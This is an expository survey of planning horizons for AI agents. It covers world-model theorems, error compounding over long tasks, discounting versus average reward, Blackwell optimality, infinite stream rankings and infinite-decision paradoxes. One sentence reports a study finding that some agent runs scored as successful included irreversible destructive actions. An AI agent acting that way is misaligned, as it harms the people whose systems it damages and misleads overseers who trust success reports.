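| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Making goals about four times as long halves the possible error. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate needs an accurate model if its goals are long enough. Rare events are an exception. With P = 0.01, n = 101 and f = 0.1, the limit on the error is 0.015, which is larger than P, so the agent might not know that the event can happen.

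A myopic agent, which cares only about the next step, need not have a world model. To choose between two buttons that might open a door immediately, it has to know which is more likely to work, but not the probability for each. It makes the same choice whether the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6 or 0.9 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect myopic agent's choices can't be used to put limits on the individual probabilities, so its competence doesn't prove that it has a world model, though it may have one.

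The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, in which the agent sees everything and can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their world and to agents that randomise. For agents that randomise, f must be below 1/2, because an agent that chose its switch by tossing a coin would achieve at least half of the best possible success rate while revealing nothing.

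The assumption that every state stays reachable is harder to accept, since a real agent can break things it can't repair. Requiring the agent to succeed at every kind of long goal is also demanding, although the proof uses only a small set of these goals. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method still recovered a good model from an agent that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agent did well on average.

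Richens and colleagues stress that the theorem shows that the agent's policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. We therefore can't infer from the theorem how far ahead the agent plans. An agent could still satisfy the theorem by acting on accurate value estimates, one step at a time.

### How errors build up over long runs

An agent that knows what to do can still fail by making mistakes while doing it. If each step succeeds with probability q and one error ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is qⁿ. At 99% per step, this is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. The agent has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps at 99% per step, or 693 steps at 99.9%, so small improvements per step can make much longer tasks possible.

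Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated execution from planning by giving models the plan and the knowledge they needed. Models still failed when simple tasks became longer. They made more mistakes when the preceding text contained their own errors, and larger models had the same problem. Reasoning before answering reduced the effect of earlier errors.

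*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) measured the decline in embodied tasks, where a model directs something like a robot, at four increasing lengths.

| Model | Shortest | Second | Third | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92.6% | 40.7% | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.3% | 25.9% | 11.1% | 3.7% |

Both models date from 2025, and newer ones complete far longer tasks. The formula qⁿ is only a rough guide to how success falls. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, reports measured results both above and below the formula's values.

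*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports 23,392 runs by ten models, in which success on longer tasks was sometimes lower and sometimes higher than a constant failure rate would predict. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. At a constant failure rate, it would have completed 0.758⁴, or 33%, of tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22%. The average across all ten models fell from 76% to 51%, whereas the same calculation gives about 34%. Three models still completed at least 79% of the longest tasks.

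Success can fall faster than the formula predicts if one error leads to others. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after a first mistake. Later steps may also be harder.

Success rates can fall more slowly as tasks get longer if agents notice and repair their mistakes. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten errors has an uncorrected error rate of 0.1%, so it can handle tasks ten times as long. But success rates can overstate an agent's reliability. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used human labels for every step of 2,620 runs and found that some runs counted as solved included irreversible destructive actions.

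A constant risk of making an error that ruins the task reduces the value of later rewards, just as a constant risk of being switched off does. An agent that becomes more reliable should therefore choose later rewards more often, even though its goal hasn't changed.

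## Measures of success for an agent with no end and no discounting

An agent that has no end point and doesn't discount needs a way to compare futures other than by total reward, which may be infinite whatever it does. Hutter (2003) faced this problem in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to those that shorter programs can produce, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter calls the choice of horizon the "only significant arbitrariness" in the model.

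### Options for an ideal agent

The simplest option is to assume a fixed lifetime. This gives the right answer if the designer knows how long the agent will run, but people often decide how long to run an agent based on how well it is doing.

A constant discount factor γ suits an agent that has the same chance of surviving every step. Without such a fact to justify it, choosing γ only replaces one arbitrary time scale, the lifetime, with another, 1/(1−γ) steps.

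A horizon that grows with the agent's age, as under power discounting, needs no fixed time scale. For example, if step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)), then at step 1,000 half of the remaining weight lies in the next 1,000 steps. Hutter notes that people also seem to plan about as far ahead as they have lived. He thinks such a horizon might be enough in practice, but is uneasy about limiting an ideal agent's foresight from the start.

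Hutter therefore prefers the weight 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the number k. The horizon then grows faster than any computable function, but the sum of the weights stays finite. However, nobody can compute these weights exactly, and because round numbers have short descriptions, the agent cares more about step 1,000,000 than about most of the steps just before it.

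The remaining option is to let the lifetime grow without limit. Each lifetime has a best next action, and the agent picks one that is best for arbitrarily long lifetimes. At least one such action exists if the number of actions is finite, but in some environments the agent postpones its reward forever and receives nothing.

Hutter did not settle whether any huge, simple lifetime, such as 2^(2^16) steps, would work just as well, or whether the horizon is a central problem for every planning system.

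### Total and average reward

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001) compares an endless future that produces two units of value at every step with another that produces one unit at every step. The first seems clearly better, but both totals are infinite.

*Average reward* separates them. It is the long-run reward per step,

g = limit of (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)/T as T grows

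which is 2 for the first future and 1 for the second.

The rewards from any finite stretch of behaviour, however long, do not affect the limiting average. Suppose policy A earns 1 at every step, while policy B earns nothing for a million steps and then 1 at every step. B's average is 0.9 after ten million steps and 0.999 after a billion, and it approaches 1, the same limit as A's. Hutter points out that an agent can follow any policy for its first k steps and the best one afterwards without lowering its limiting average, at least if its early actions do no permanent damage. Since k can be any finite number, an observer who watches for a finite time may never see the agent do anything useful.

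A policy can keep losing reward forever without lowering its long-run average. For example, a policy that earns 0 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and 1 at every other step, loses only 30 rewards in the first billion steps. Its long-run average is still 1, even though its total loss grows without limit.

Sometimes a long-run average doesn't exist. If an agent's rewards are one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each run twice as long as the last, its average reward swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

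### Bias and Blackwell optimality

*Bias* settles ties like the one between A and B. It adds up the differences between each reward and the long-run average:

b = (r₁ − g) + (r₂ − g) + (r₃ − g) + …

A's bias is 0 and B's is −1,000,000. A bias-optimal policy has the highest bias among the policies with the highest average, and Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that one always exists if the numbers of states and actions are finite. (With rewards such as 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the running total alternates between two values, and the usual remedy is to take their average.)

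Bias still doesn't account for timing. A single reward of 1 gives an average reward of 0 and a bias of 1, whether it arrives now or at the next step. A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if it is best for every discount factor γ below 1 that is close enough to 1. The reward is worth 1 now but only γ at the next step, so a Blackwell optimal policy takes it now.

In each row of the table, the first stream is better by the criterion named, and all coarser criteria leave a tie.

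| First stream | Second stream | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 at every step | 1 at every step | average reward |
| 1 at every step | 0 for a million steps, then 1 at every step | bias |
| 1, then 0 forever | 0, 1, then 0 forever | Blackwell optimality |
| 1, 1, 1, then 0 forever | 0, 3, then 0 forever | Blackwell optimality |

The criteria come in this order because, in a finite problem, a policy's discounted return is

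g/(1−γ) + b + terms that shrink to zero as γ approaches 1

When γ is close to 1, the first term outweighs everything else, so the policy with the higher average has the higher discounted return. If the averages are equal, the policy with the higher bias does better, and if the biases are equal too, the shrinking terms are compared in order, starting with the one that shrinks most slowly. In the third row the discounted returns differ by 1 − γ. In the last row they differ by (1−γ)², which shrinks faster, so the policies stay tied for one more term. Denis describes Blackwell optimality as the top of this hierarchy, because a Blackwell-optimal policy is also best at every level below.

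David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every problem with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal for every discount factor γ close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) set out the argument in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. The value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies are either always equal or equal at only finitely many points. There are finitely many policies that assign a fixed action to each state, so there is a last value of γ below 1 at which any two of them swap rank. The same policies stay best for every γ between that value and 1.

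Pitera and Stettner (2026) point out in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* that with infinitely many states, the proof fails and a Blackwell-optimal policy may not exist. For example, suppose an agent chooses once between the stream of doubling runs and a steady 0.5 per step. Multiplying a discounted return by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average of the rewards, which is always 0.5 for the steady option. For the doubling runs, it is 0.503 at γ = 0.995, 0.498 at γ = 0.9975 and 0.503 again at γ = 0.99875. The better option keeps changing as γ approaches 1, so neither is best for every γ close enough to 1.

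Pitera and Stettner also show that the theorem doesn't carry over directly to agents that dislike risk. The best discounted policy for such an agent may change over time, even in a finite problem.

### Why nobody can name γ in advance

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the *Blackwell discount factor* as the value of γ above which the best discounted policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. It exists in every finite problem, but its value depends on the problem, so a γ very close to 1 may still be too low.

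Denis shows this with what the paper calls distracting long horizon problems. An agent can stay where it is for a small reward at every step, say 0.01, or walk H steps without reward to a place that gives 1 at every step. Staying is worth 0.01/(1−γ) and walking is worth γᴴ/(1−γ), so walking is better only if γᴴ is greater than 0.01.

| Steps to the better place | γ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.631 |
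| 100 | 0.955 |
| 1,000 | 0.9954 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999954 |

Hutter's objection to a constant γ implies that, for any γ, a long enough walk will make the agent settle for the lower average reward. A designer who knows the distance and both rewards can calculate a γ that avoids this. Denis proves that knowing only two of these three isn't enough, because for every γ there is a problem that fits the two known facts in which the agent still settles for the lower average.

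Raising γ until the agent's choice stops changing doesn't work either. Grand-Clément and Petrik show how to build a problem with two options where the better option changes any number of times, at values of γ chosen in advance. An engineer who sees the same choice at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 can't rule out a change at 0.9999.

If the designer knows every probability and reward exactly, Grand-Clément and Petrik provide a formula for a γ that is certain to be high enough. But the formula is extremely conservative. For a problem with two states, in which all probabilities and rewards are multiples of a tenth and no reward exceeds 1, it gives a γ with an effective horizon of about 2.5 × 10²² steps. A computer can still solve the problem exactly with such a γ, but the formula doesn't help an agent that has to learn the probabilities by trial.

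Knowing the threshold may not be enough for a learning agent. Denis tested an algorithm that guarantees a nearly best policy, using a problem with a threshold of about 0.847. With γ set just above the threshold, all five runs ended with the wrong policy, after an average of 26 billion samples. The right and wrong policies had almost the same discounted value at that γ, so the wrong one counted as nearly best. With γ = 0.85, all five runs found the right policy.

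Engineers often raise γ towards 1 and hope to get close to a Blackwell-optimal policy. According to *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), this works best when the best action is much better than the alternatives.

### Discounting when states share values

Another objection to discounting applies to endless tasks with too many states to handle one by one. Agents in such tasks rely on *function approximation*, for example a neural network, so what they learn about one state also changes how they behave in others.

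Suppose policy A is worth 5 in one state and 2 in another, while policy B is worth 3 and 4. An agent that can choose its action separately in each state can combine them into a policy worth at least 5 in the first state and 4 in the second. With function approximation, the agent may have to pick A or B, and neither is better in both states. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) concludes that no policy is then optimal, and recommends maximising average reward.

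One option is to score each policy by a weighted average of its discounted returns from each state. If the weights are the shares of time the policy spends in each state in the long run, the discount factor γ does not affect how policies rank. An agent observed at a random moment in its long-run routine expects the policy's average reward, g, at every step, so its expected discounted return is g/(1−γ), which is highest for the policy with the highest g, whatever the value of γ.

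Weighting each state by how likely the agent is to start there keeps γ relevant and gives every policy a single score. Discounting can therefore define a proper optimisation problem, but the solution depends on where the agent starts. That is reasonable for a robot that always starts at its charging station, but harder to defend for a task that runs forever, where *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* argues that the starting state shouldn't matter.

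A drawback of average reward is that a tiny change in a policy can cause a huge change in its score. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step while it stays in a good state and 0 forever after it leaves. A policy that never leaves has an average of 1, while one that leaves with a probability of one in a billion at each step has an average of 0. Discounted with γ = 0.99, the two policies score almost the same. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that such jumps can make it hard to improve a policy by small adjustments, which is how neural networks normally learn.

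### When average and discounted value agree

Two measures of an agent's long-run success are its average reward from the first step to step m, as m grows, and the discount-weighted average of its rewards from step k onwards, as its age k grows. Hutter proved in 2006 that if both measures approach a limit, the limits are equal. This holds for any endless sequence of rewards between 0 and 1, and any discount weights that never increase and have a finite sum. The result differs from Blackwell's, in which γ approaches 1, because the sequence of weights stays fixed.

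One of the two limits can exist without the other. With rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the average approaches 1/2, but with γ = 0.9 the discounted average has no limit, because it is 0.526 whenever the next reward is 1 and 0.474 whenever it is 0. The stream of doubling runs has no long-run average, but its discounted average approaches 1/2 under weights of 1/(k ln²k), for which the horizon grows faster than the agent's age. When the horizon grows in proportion to age, as with the weights 1/(k(k+1)), either both limits exist or neither does. Hutter recommends those weights partly for this reason.

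The theorem compares two ways of scoring the same rewards. It doesn't imply that agents with different discounts receive equal rewards. In the long-walk problem, an impatient agent that stays put scores 0.01 by both measures, while a patient one that walks scores 1 by both.

### Ranking endless streams

Economists face the same difficulty when they compare policies that affect every future generation. They would like a ranking of endless streams of value that is complete, so that it compares every pair, and transitive, so that it contains no cycles. They would also like it to meet two conditions:

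- **Equal treatment:** swapping the values at any two times leaves a stream exactly as good as before.
- **Improvement:** a stream that is no worse at any time, and better at some time, is better overall.

Equal treatment allows any finite number of swaps. Allowing infinitely many would contradict the improvement condition, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with the streams 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The first is better at the second step and equal everywhere else, so the improvement condition ranks it higher. But both contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so each is a reordering of the other, and equal treatment with infinitely many swaps would rank them equally.

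Even with finite swaps, the two conditions are hard to satisfy together. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, recounts the main results. Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no complete, transitive ranking that meets both conditions is continuous, where continuity means that small enough changes to all the values can't reverse a strict preference. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that no such ranking, continuous or not, can come from giving each stream a number and preferring the stream with the higher number.

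The second result has a short proof, which works even if every value is 0 or 1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. For each number x between 0 and 1, let A(x) be the stream that has a 1 at step n if qₙ is less than x, and a 0 otherwise. Let B(x) be the same stream with one of its 0s changed to 1. Then:

1. B(x) is better than A(x), by the improvement condition.
2. If y is greater than x, A(y) has all the 1s of A(x) and infinitely many more. Moving the extra 1 in B(x) to one of those additional places leaves B(x) equally good, by equal treatment. A(y) then has a 1 wherever B(x) does, and others besides, so A(y) is better than B(x).
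3. If streams had numerical scores, the gap between the scores of A(x) and B(x) would therefore lie entirely below the gap for A(y) and B(y).
4. Every gap contains a fraction, and no two gaps overlap, so each x would have a fraction of its own. But there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so such scores can't exist.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings with both properties exist. The proof starts with a partial ranking, in which one stream ranks above another if reordering finitely many of its entries can make it no worse at any step and better at some step. It then extends this ranking to all pairs using the *axiom of choice*, which guarantees that certain mathematical objects exist without giving a way to construct them.

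Zame and Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, showed that the lack of a construction is unavoidable. The weaker axioms behind most of economics and classical analysis can't prove that such a ranking exists. Even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can write down a definition that provably picks one out. (Zame also argued that any ranking with equal treatment must leave almost all pairs of streams without a strict preference. Greinecker and Nielsen, in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?: Correction*, gave a counterexample, but confirmed that the other results stand.)

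The results use different versions of the improvement condition. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) gives the exact point at which numerical scores become possible for one of the weaker versions. In every row of the table, equal treatment covers finite reorderings.

| Result | One stream must rank above another if it is… | Conclusion |
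|---|---|---|
| Diamond | no worse at any time and better at some time | no complete ranking is continuous |
| Basu and Mitra | no worse at any time and better at some time | no numerical score exists |
| Lauwers | no worse at any time and better at infinitely many | no complete ranking has an explicit description |
| Zame | better at every time, with values anywhere from 0 to 1 | no complete ranking has an explicit description |
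| Dubey and Laguzzi | no worse at any time and better at all but finitely many | a score exists exactly when the possible values contain no set ordered like the integers, endless in both directions |

Dubey and Laguzzi (2020) observe in *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* that the condition in Zame's row is trivial if the only possible values are 0 and 1. One stream is then better than another at every time only if the first is all 1s and the second is all 0s, so a ranking can satisfy the condition by putting the all-0 stream last and treating the rest as equal.

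The scores that Dubey and Laguzzi construct are explicit but hardly useful for guiding an agent. When each step has a value of 0 or 1, a stream with fewer 0s scores higher, and all streams with infinitely many 0s score the same. An agent that fails once every million steps therefore gets the same score as one that always fails.

These results matter less for an agent with one well-defined task than for a fully general one. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the designer only has to compare the available policies, and Blackwell's theorem guarantees that at least one is Blackwell optimal. This is possible because Blackwell optimality doesn't treat all times equally, since it prefers a reward of 1 now to a reward of 1 at the next step. (Zame lists the same comparison among rankings that treat all times equally, but this example shows that it doesn't.) AIXI, a fully general agent,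 may face any computable environment, so its designer can't rely on Blackwell's theorem.

### Putting the time preference in the environment

Hutter prefers the very far-sighted weights 2^(−K(k)) partly because an agent that uses them acts as if it had a shorter horizon when the environment's rewards shrink over time. In the simplest case, the agent doesn't discount at all and its environment multiplies the reward at step k by 0.9ᵏ. The total reward is then finite, and the agent acts exactly as if it had a γ of 0.9. The same agent could therefore serve for every task, with each task supplying its own time preference.

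A task's rewards can shorten an agent's horizon but usually can't lengthen it. To make an agent with γ = 0.9 act patiently, rewards would have to grow by a ninth at every step, so a reward after 100 steps would have to be about 38,000 times its normal size. Rewards usually have an upper limit, so it makes sense to give a general agent far-sighted weights and let each task shorten its horizon.

Moving the time preference into the environment is convincing when the environment really has one, such as an interest rate or a risk that the task will end. Otherwise, it only moves the arbitrary choice from the agent's designer to the person who sets the rewards. Suppose someone wants an agent to keep a nuclear waste store safe, with every year counting equally. The undiscounted total is infinite again unless the yearly rewards shrink, and shrinking them gives the agent a different task from the one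 its owner wanted.

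## Decisions in which waiting is always better

Hutter considered having an agent with no end point choose the action that stays best as its lifetime grows without limit. In some environments that action is always to wait, so the agent never receives any reward.

### The agent that works forever

Hutter imagines an agent that earns s² days of holiday by working s days in a row. Each day of holiday brings a reward of 1, and each day of work brings nothing. If the agent has 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 and rest for the other 100. Two separate five-day stretches of work would earn only 50 days off in total. An agent that repeatedly works for two days and then rests for four spends only two thirds of its time on holiday.

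With 10,100 days, the agent should work for 100 days before its first day off, and with about a million days it should work for 1,000. After s days of work, one more day of work takes up one day and adds 2s + 1 days of holiday, so it is worthwhile as long as there is time left to use them. If there is no last day, there is always time left, so the agent works forever and never takes a day off, which is the worst possible result.

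Nothing in the environment forces the agent into this trap. It could work one day and rest one, work two and rest four, work three and rest nine, and so on. After 100 rounds it would have worked 5,050 days and rested 338,350, and its average reward would keep rising towards 1, the highest possible. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward would avoid the trap. The mistake is to assume that what is best for every long finite lifetime is also best for an endless one.

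Average reward doesn't help with a one-off prize that keeps growing, like the one an agent with a receding horizon never collects. In Hutter's version, the prize is worth (k−1)/k at step k. An agent with no last step never collects it either, although it could have had 0.99 at step 100 or 0.999 at step 1,000. A single prize adds nothing to a long-run average, so by that measure collecting it is no better than waiting forever.

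### Wine that never stops improving

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* reprints a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983. Ordinary wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but a bottle of "EverBetter Wine" improves forever. The puzzle is when its owner should drink it.

Suppose a bottle of wine is worth t if its owner drinks it after t years. No date is best, because drinking it a year later is always better. Never drinking the wine is worth 0, which is worse than drinking it on any date after today. So every option, including never, is worse than some other option. An owner who compares only "this year" with "next year" will always wait, and so will never drink the wine.

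The problem arises because the result improves the longer the owner waits before drinking, yet waiting forever is worth nothing.

Waiting can even hurt at every step. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a man in Purgatory whom God offers two days in Heaven for one day in Hell. A day in Heaven is as good as a day in Hell is bad, so he accepts. The next evening, before he can go to Heaven, God offers him the same trade again, and he accepts again. After n days in Hell he has earned 2n days in Heaven, but he accepts every offer, so he spends eternity in Hell.

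### Profitable steps that add up to nothing

Barrett and Arntzenius, in *An Infinite Decision Puzzle*, show that always taking the most profitable option can leave an agent worse off than always taking the least profitable one. The agent starts with no money, next to an endless stack of dollar bills numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At the nth choice it has two options:

- take one bill from the top of the stack, or
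- take 2ⁿ⁺¹ bills, then hand back the lowest-numbered bill it holds, which the other side destroys.

The second option brings a profit of $3 at the first choice, $7 at the second and $15 at the third, while the first option always brings $1. After ten choices, an agent that always takes the second option has $4,082, and one that always takes the first has $10.

But the first agent hands back bill 1 at the first choice, bill 2 at the second, and so on. Once it has made all of the infinitely many choices, it has no bills left, because it handed back each one at some point. The other agent never hands back a bill and ends up with infinitely many.

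If the agent takes the second option only a million times, it loses a million bills out of infinitely many, which does no lasting harm. It ends up with nothing only if it takes that option infinitely often, so no single choice ruins it.

The loss occurs only if the series finishes. In a similar puzzle, Arntzenius and colleagues make the series finish by timing the offers at 12:00, 12:30, 12:45 and so on, so that infinitely many fit into an hour. An agent that makes one choice a day never reaches the end, and the greedy agent is richer on every day of its existence. The puzzle refutes the general principle that the best choice at every step gives the best total, but it doesn't predict what would happen to a real machine.

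### Agents that can and cannot bind themselves

Arntzenius and colleagues trace these disasters to the agent's inability to make binding commitments. In their main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster. She may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her from the Garden of Eden. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, values the pieces at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion at −10.

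Satan argues that Eve should take the first piece. If she takes finitely many others, one more won't get her expelled, and if she takes infinitely many, refusing this one won't save her. Either way she is better off by 1/2. The same argument works for every piece, so Eve takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9.

If Eve must choose a complete list of pieces all at once, the argument fails. With a finite number of possible lists, one of them must be best, and it must include every piece that is worth taking whatever else she takes. With infinitely many lists, there may be no best one, but Eve can choose a list with a large finite number of pieces.

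If Eve decides one piece at a time, the result depends on whether she can *bind* herself, that is, precommit irrevocably. If she can, she might bind herself to take the first million pieces and no more. If she can't, she may make the same plan, but after a million pieces she has the same reason as before to take another. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she is sure her present choice has no influence on her later ones, rationality requires her to take every piece. They compare her to an infinite team of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37.

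On this view, Eve's misfortune comes from her inability to bind herself and doesn't show that she was irrational. Meacham disagrees. He thinks that leading people to a foreseeable disaster counts against a theory of rational choice, even when binding themselves would have saved them. Both sides accept that an agent does better in such cases if it can bind itself, and this matters more to someone designing an agent than the dispute does.

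The wine differs from the apple in that drinking it ends the problem. If the owner expects never to drink it later, the right choice is to drink it now. So an owner who foresees the endless delay might seem able to escape it without binding.

That doesn't work either. Suppose that in year t the owner expects to choose well next year. Drinking the wine next year would bring t + 1, so next year's choice will be worth at least that much, and the owner should wait. But the same reasoning applies every year, so the owner never drinks the wine, and next year's choice is really worth 0. If the owner foresees this, drinking now is better. No set of expectations about the later choices is both correct and consistent with choosing well every year.

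### Leaving the job to a successor

In the *procrastination paradox*, agents delay because they trust later agents. Each agent in an endless line can press a button or leave it to the next. They all want someone to press it eventually, and don't mind who or when. Each agent reasons that its successor wants the same thing and will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't need to press the button itself. Because every agent reasons this way, nobody ever presses it.

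The paradox arose from attempts to design agents that can rely on their successors' reasoning. This is difficult if the agents reason by formal proof. One proof system trusts another about a statement if it can prove "if the other system proves this, it is true". *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains Löb's theorem, which implies that a system can trust itself only about statements it can already prove. An agent therefore can't simply assume that whatever an identical successor proves is true.

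*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* replaces proofs with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about what programs will do, even if those programs also consult the oracle. Let bᵢ be the probability that agent i or a later agent presses the button. Agent i must press it if bᵢ₊₁ is less than 1, and may choose whether to press it if bᵢ₊₁ equals 1.

Suppose some bᵢ were less than 1. Then bᵢ₊₁ would also be less than 1, because it covers fewer agents. Agent i would then have to press the button, which would make bᵢ equal to 1, a contradiction. So every bᵢ must be 1. But this doesn't constrain what any particular agent does, so the oracle can consistently report to every agent that someone will press the button even if none of them ever does.

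If there were a last agent, the problem would disappear, because that agent would have no successor to rely on and would press the button if nobody else had. In the comments on the post, one participant compares the paradox to a proof by induction without a base case. Another finds it hard to take seriously because infinite situations seem so unlikely. The reply is that a person sees at once that the only way to be sure is to press the button now, so a theory of reasoning that doesn't account for this is incomplete.

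Discounting also removes the problem. If pressing the button is worth 1 now and 0.9 at the next step, leaving it to a successor is worth at most 0.9, so the first agent presses it. The post also discusses a more general requirement, that sufficiently late actions make very little difference to the result. One participant points out a drawback by asking whether a wonderful civilisation that died out after some finite time could ever be almost as good as one that lasted forever. Anyone who discounts has to say yes, because nearly all the weight falls within some finite number of steps.

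### A paradox that leaves out the money at risk

*An optimal stopping paradox*, a 2019 post, describes an owner deciding when to sell a company. The company is worth βt after t years, but it has a constant risk α of shutting down, in which case the owner gets nothing. The probability that it survives for t years is e^(−αt).

According to the post, the owner faces the same problem at every moment because the value keeps growing at the same rate and the risk stays the same. If waiting is right at the start, it is therefore always right, and the owner waits until the company fails. On this argument, discounting can't change the outcome because waiting brings extra reward and selling doesn't.

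The reply is that the owner already has something to lose. At time t, waiting for a short time dt brings a gain of about β dt, but there is a probability of α dt that the owner loses the whole βt. Waiting is worthwhile only if

β dt > α dt × βt, or t < 1/α

The amount at risk rises each year while the growth stays the same. With a risk of 10% a year and growth of $1 million a year, the owner should sell after ten years. At year 5, selling brings $5 million, while waiting until year 10 is worth 10 × e^(−0.5), or about $6.1 million. At year 10, selling brings $10 million, while waiting another year is worth 11 × e^(−0.1), or about $9.95 million.

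The owner also has no reason to abandon this plan. At time t, a plan to wait a further s years is worth β(t + s)e^(−αs), which is highest when t + s = 1/α, whatever t is. An owner who looks only at the future would therefore sell on that date. Yet the post, which considers choosing the best date at the start and sticking to it, describes selling then as irrational.

The reply therefore succeeds, and it also shows why the post was wrong to dismiss discounting. If the owner discounts at rate ρ, the best date is earlier, at 1/(α + ρ). The paradox would not return even if the owner kept the accumulated value when the company failed. Waiting would then carry no risk, but it would earn β/α on average instead of nothing.

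The reply works because the company grows by a fixed *amount*, so the growth becomes small compared with the sum at risk. In a game from *The Number Choosing Game*, an agent starts with 100 and can toss a coin as often as it likes. Heads triples what it has, and tails loses everything. With x at risk, another toss has an even chance of gaining 2x or losing x, an average gain of x/2. Tossing again is therefore better on average however large x is, even after counting the sum at risk.

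After ten tosses, the agent's expected winnings are about 5,767, but it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having 5.9 million and otherwise has nothing. An agent that never stops is certain to lose everything. So is an owner who never sells a company that grows by 20% a year but has a 10% risk of failure each year.

### Ways out

When waiting is always better, an agent needs some rule for when to stop waiting, or it will never act. The table applies three such rules to Hutter's prize of (k−1)/k.

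| Rule | Setting | Step at which the agent collects |
|---|---|---|
| Stop once the prize is close enough to 1 | within 0.1 | 10 |
| | within 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Discount | γ = 0.99 | 10 or 11 |
| | γ = 0.9999 | 100 or 101 |
| Fixed lifetime | 1,000 steps | 1,000 |

Meacham suggests that if no option is best, an agent may choose a near-best one, meaning any within 1/10ⁿ of the upper limit, for some large n. If there is no upper limit, the agent may choose any option worth at least 10ⁿ. Someone has to choose n, and this affects how long the agent must wait. For the wine, 100 years is enough if n = 2, but a million years are needed if n = 6.

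If the agent decides step by step, this rule must also require it to take the *first* option that is good enough. With a tolerance of 0.01, the agent may collect Hutter's prize at step 100, but collecting at step 101 or any later step is also close enough to the limit. Without the added requirement, the agent could obey the rule and still wait forever.

**Bounding the utility.** The wine's value grows without limit, but the same problem arises when utility is bounded. Hutter's prize never exceeds 1, and the agent never collects it. *The Number Choosing Game* gives a similar example, in which an agent may name any number below 100 and receives that much utility. Whatever number it names, a larger one was available, such as 99.9 instead of 99, or 99.99 instead of 99.9.

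If utility is bounded, we can say how much an agent loses by stopping. Arntzenius and colleagues observe that the agent can then get very close to the limit by picking a large number. But the speed at which utility approaches its limit is still arbitrary. If t-year-old wine is worth t/(t + c), it reaches 99% of its maximum after 99 years with c = 1 and after 990 years with c = 10. The owner can't work out c just from knowing that the wine always improves.

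An agent that binds itself to drink the wine in year 50 will drink it then, but year 51 would have been a better choice. Choosing a date raises the original problem again, because a later date is always better, so an agent that refuses to commit until it has found the best date will never commit.

The commitment also has to be reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with observing that if Eve has even a one in ten million chance of taking each later piece by mistake, independently of the others, she is certain to take infinitely many. Unreliability helps in the wine case, because an owner with a one in a million chance each year of opening the bottle by accident is certain to drink it eventually, after a million years on average.

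**Adding a discount or a chance of ending.** An agent with discount factor γ should wait for Hutter's prize from step k to step k + 1 only if γ × k/(k+1) is greater than (k−1)/k, which is true while k is less than 1/√(1−γ). The choice of γ is arbitrary. Hutter points out that it has to be fixed in advance and asks how to choose it, since the endless delay returns as γ approaches 1.

Discounting also fails if the reward grows fast enough. Suppose the wine's value rises by 2% each year. With γ = 0.99, waiting a year multiplies its present value by 1.02 × 0.99, or about 1.01, so the owner never drinks it. With γ = 0.98, the product is just below 1, so the owner should drink it immediately. No constant γ between 0.98 and 1 makes it best to wait a while and then drink the wine.

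A real risk of ending isn't arbitrary in the same way, because the owner of the company only has to estimate that risk, α, and evidence can show that the estimate is wrong. Halving the estimate still doubles the best waiting time. If a designer instead makes up a fixed lifetime, the agent waits until the last step.

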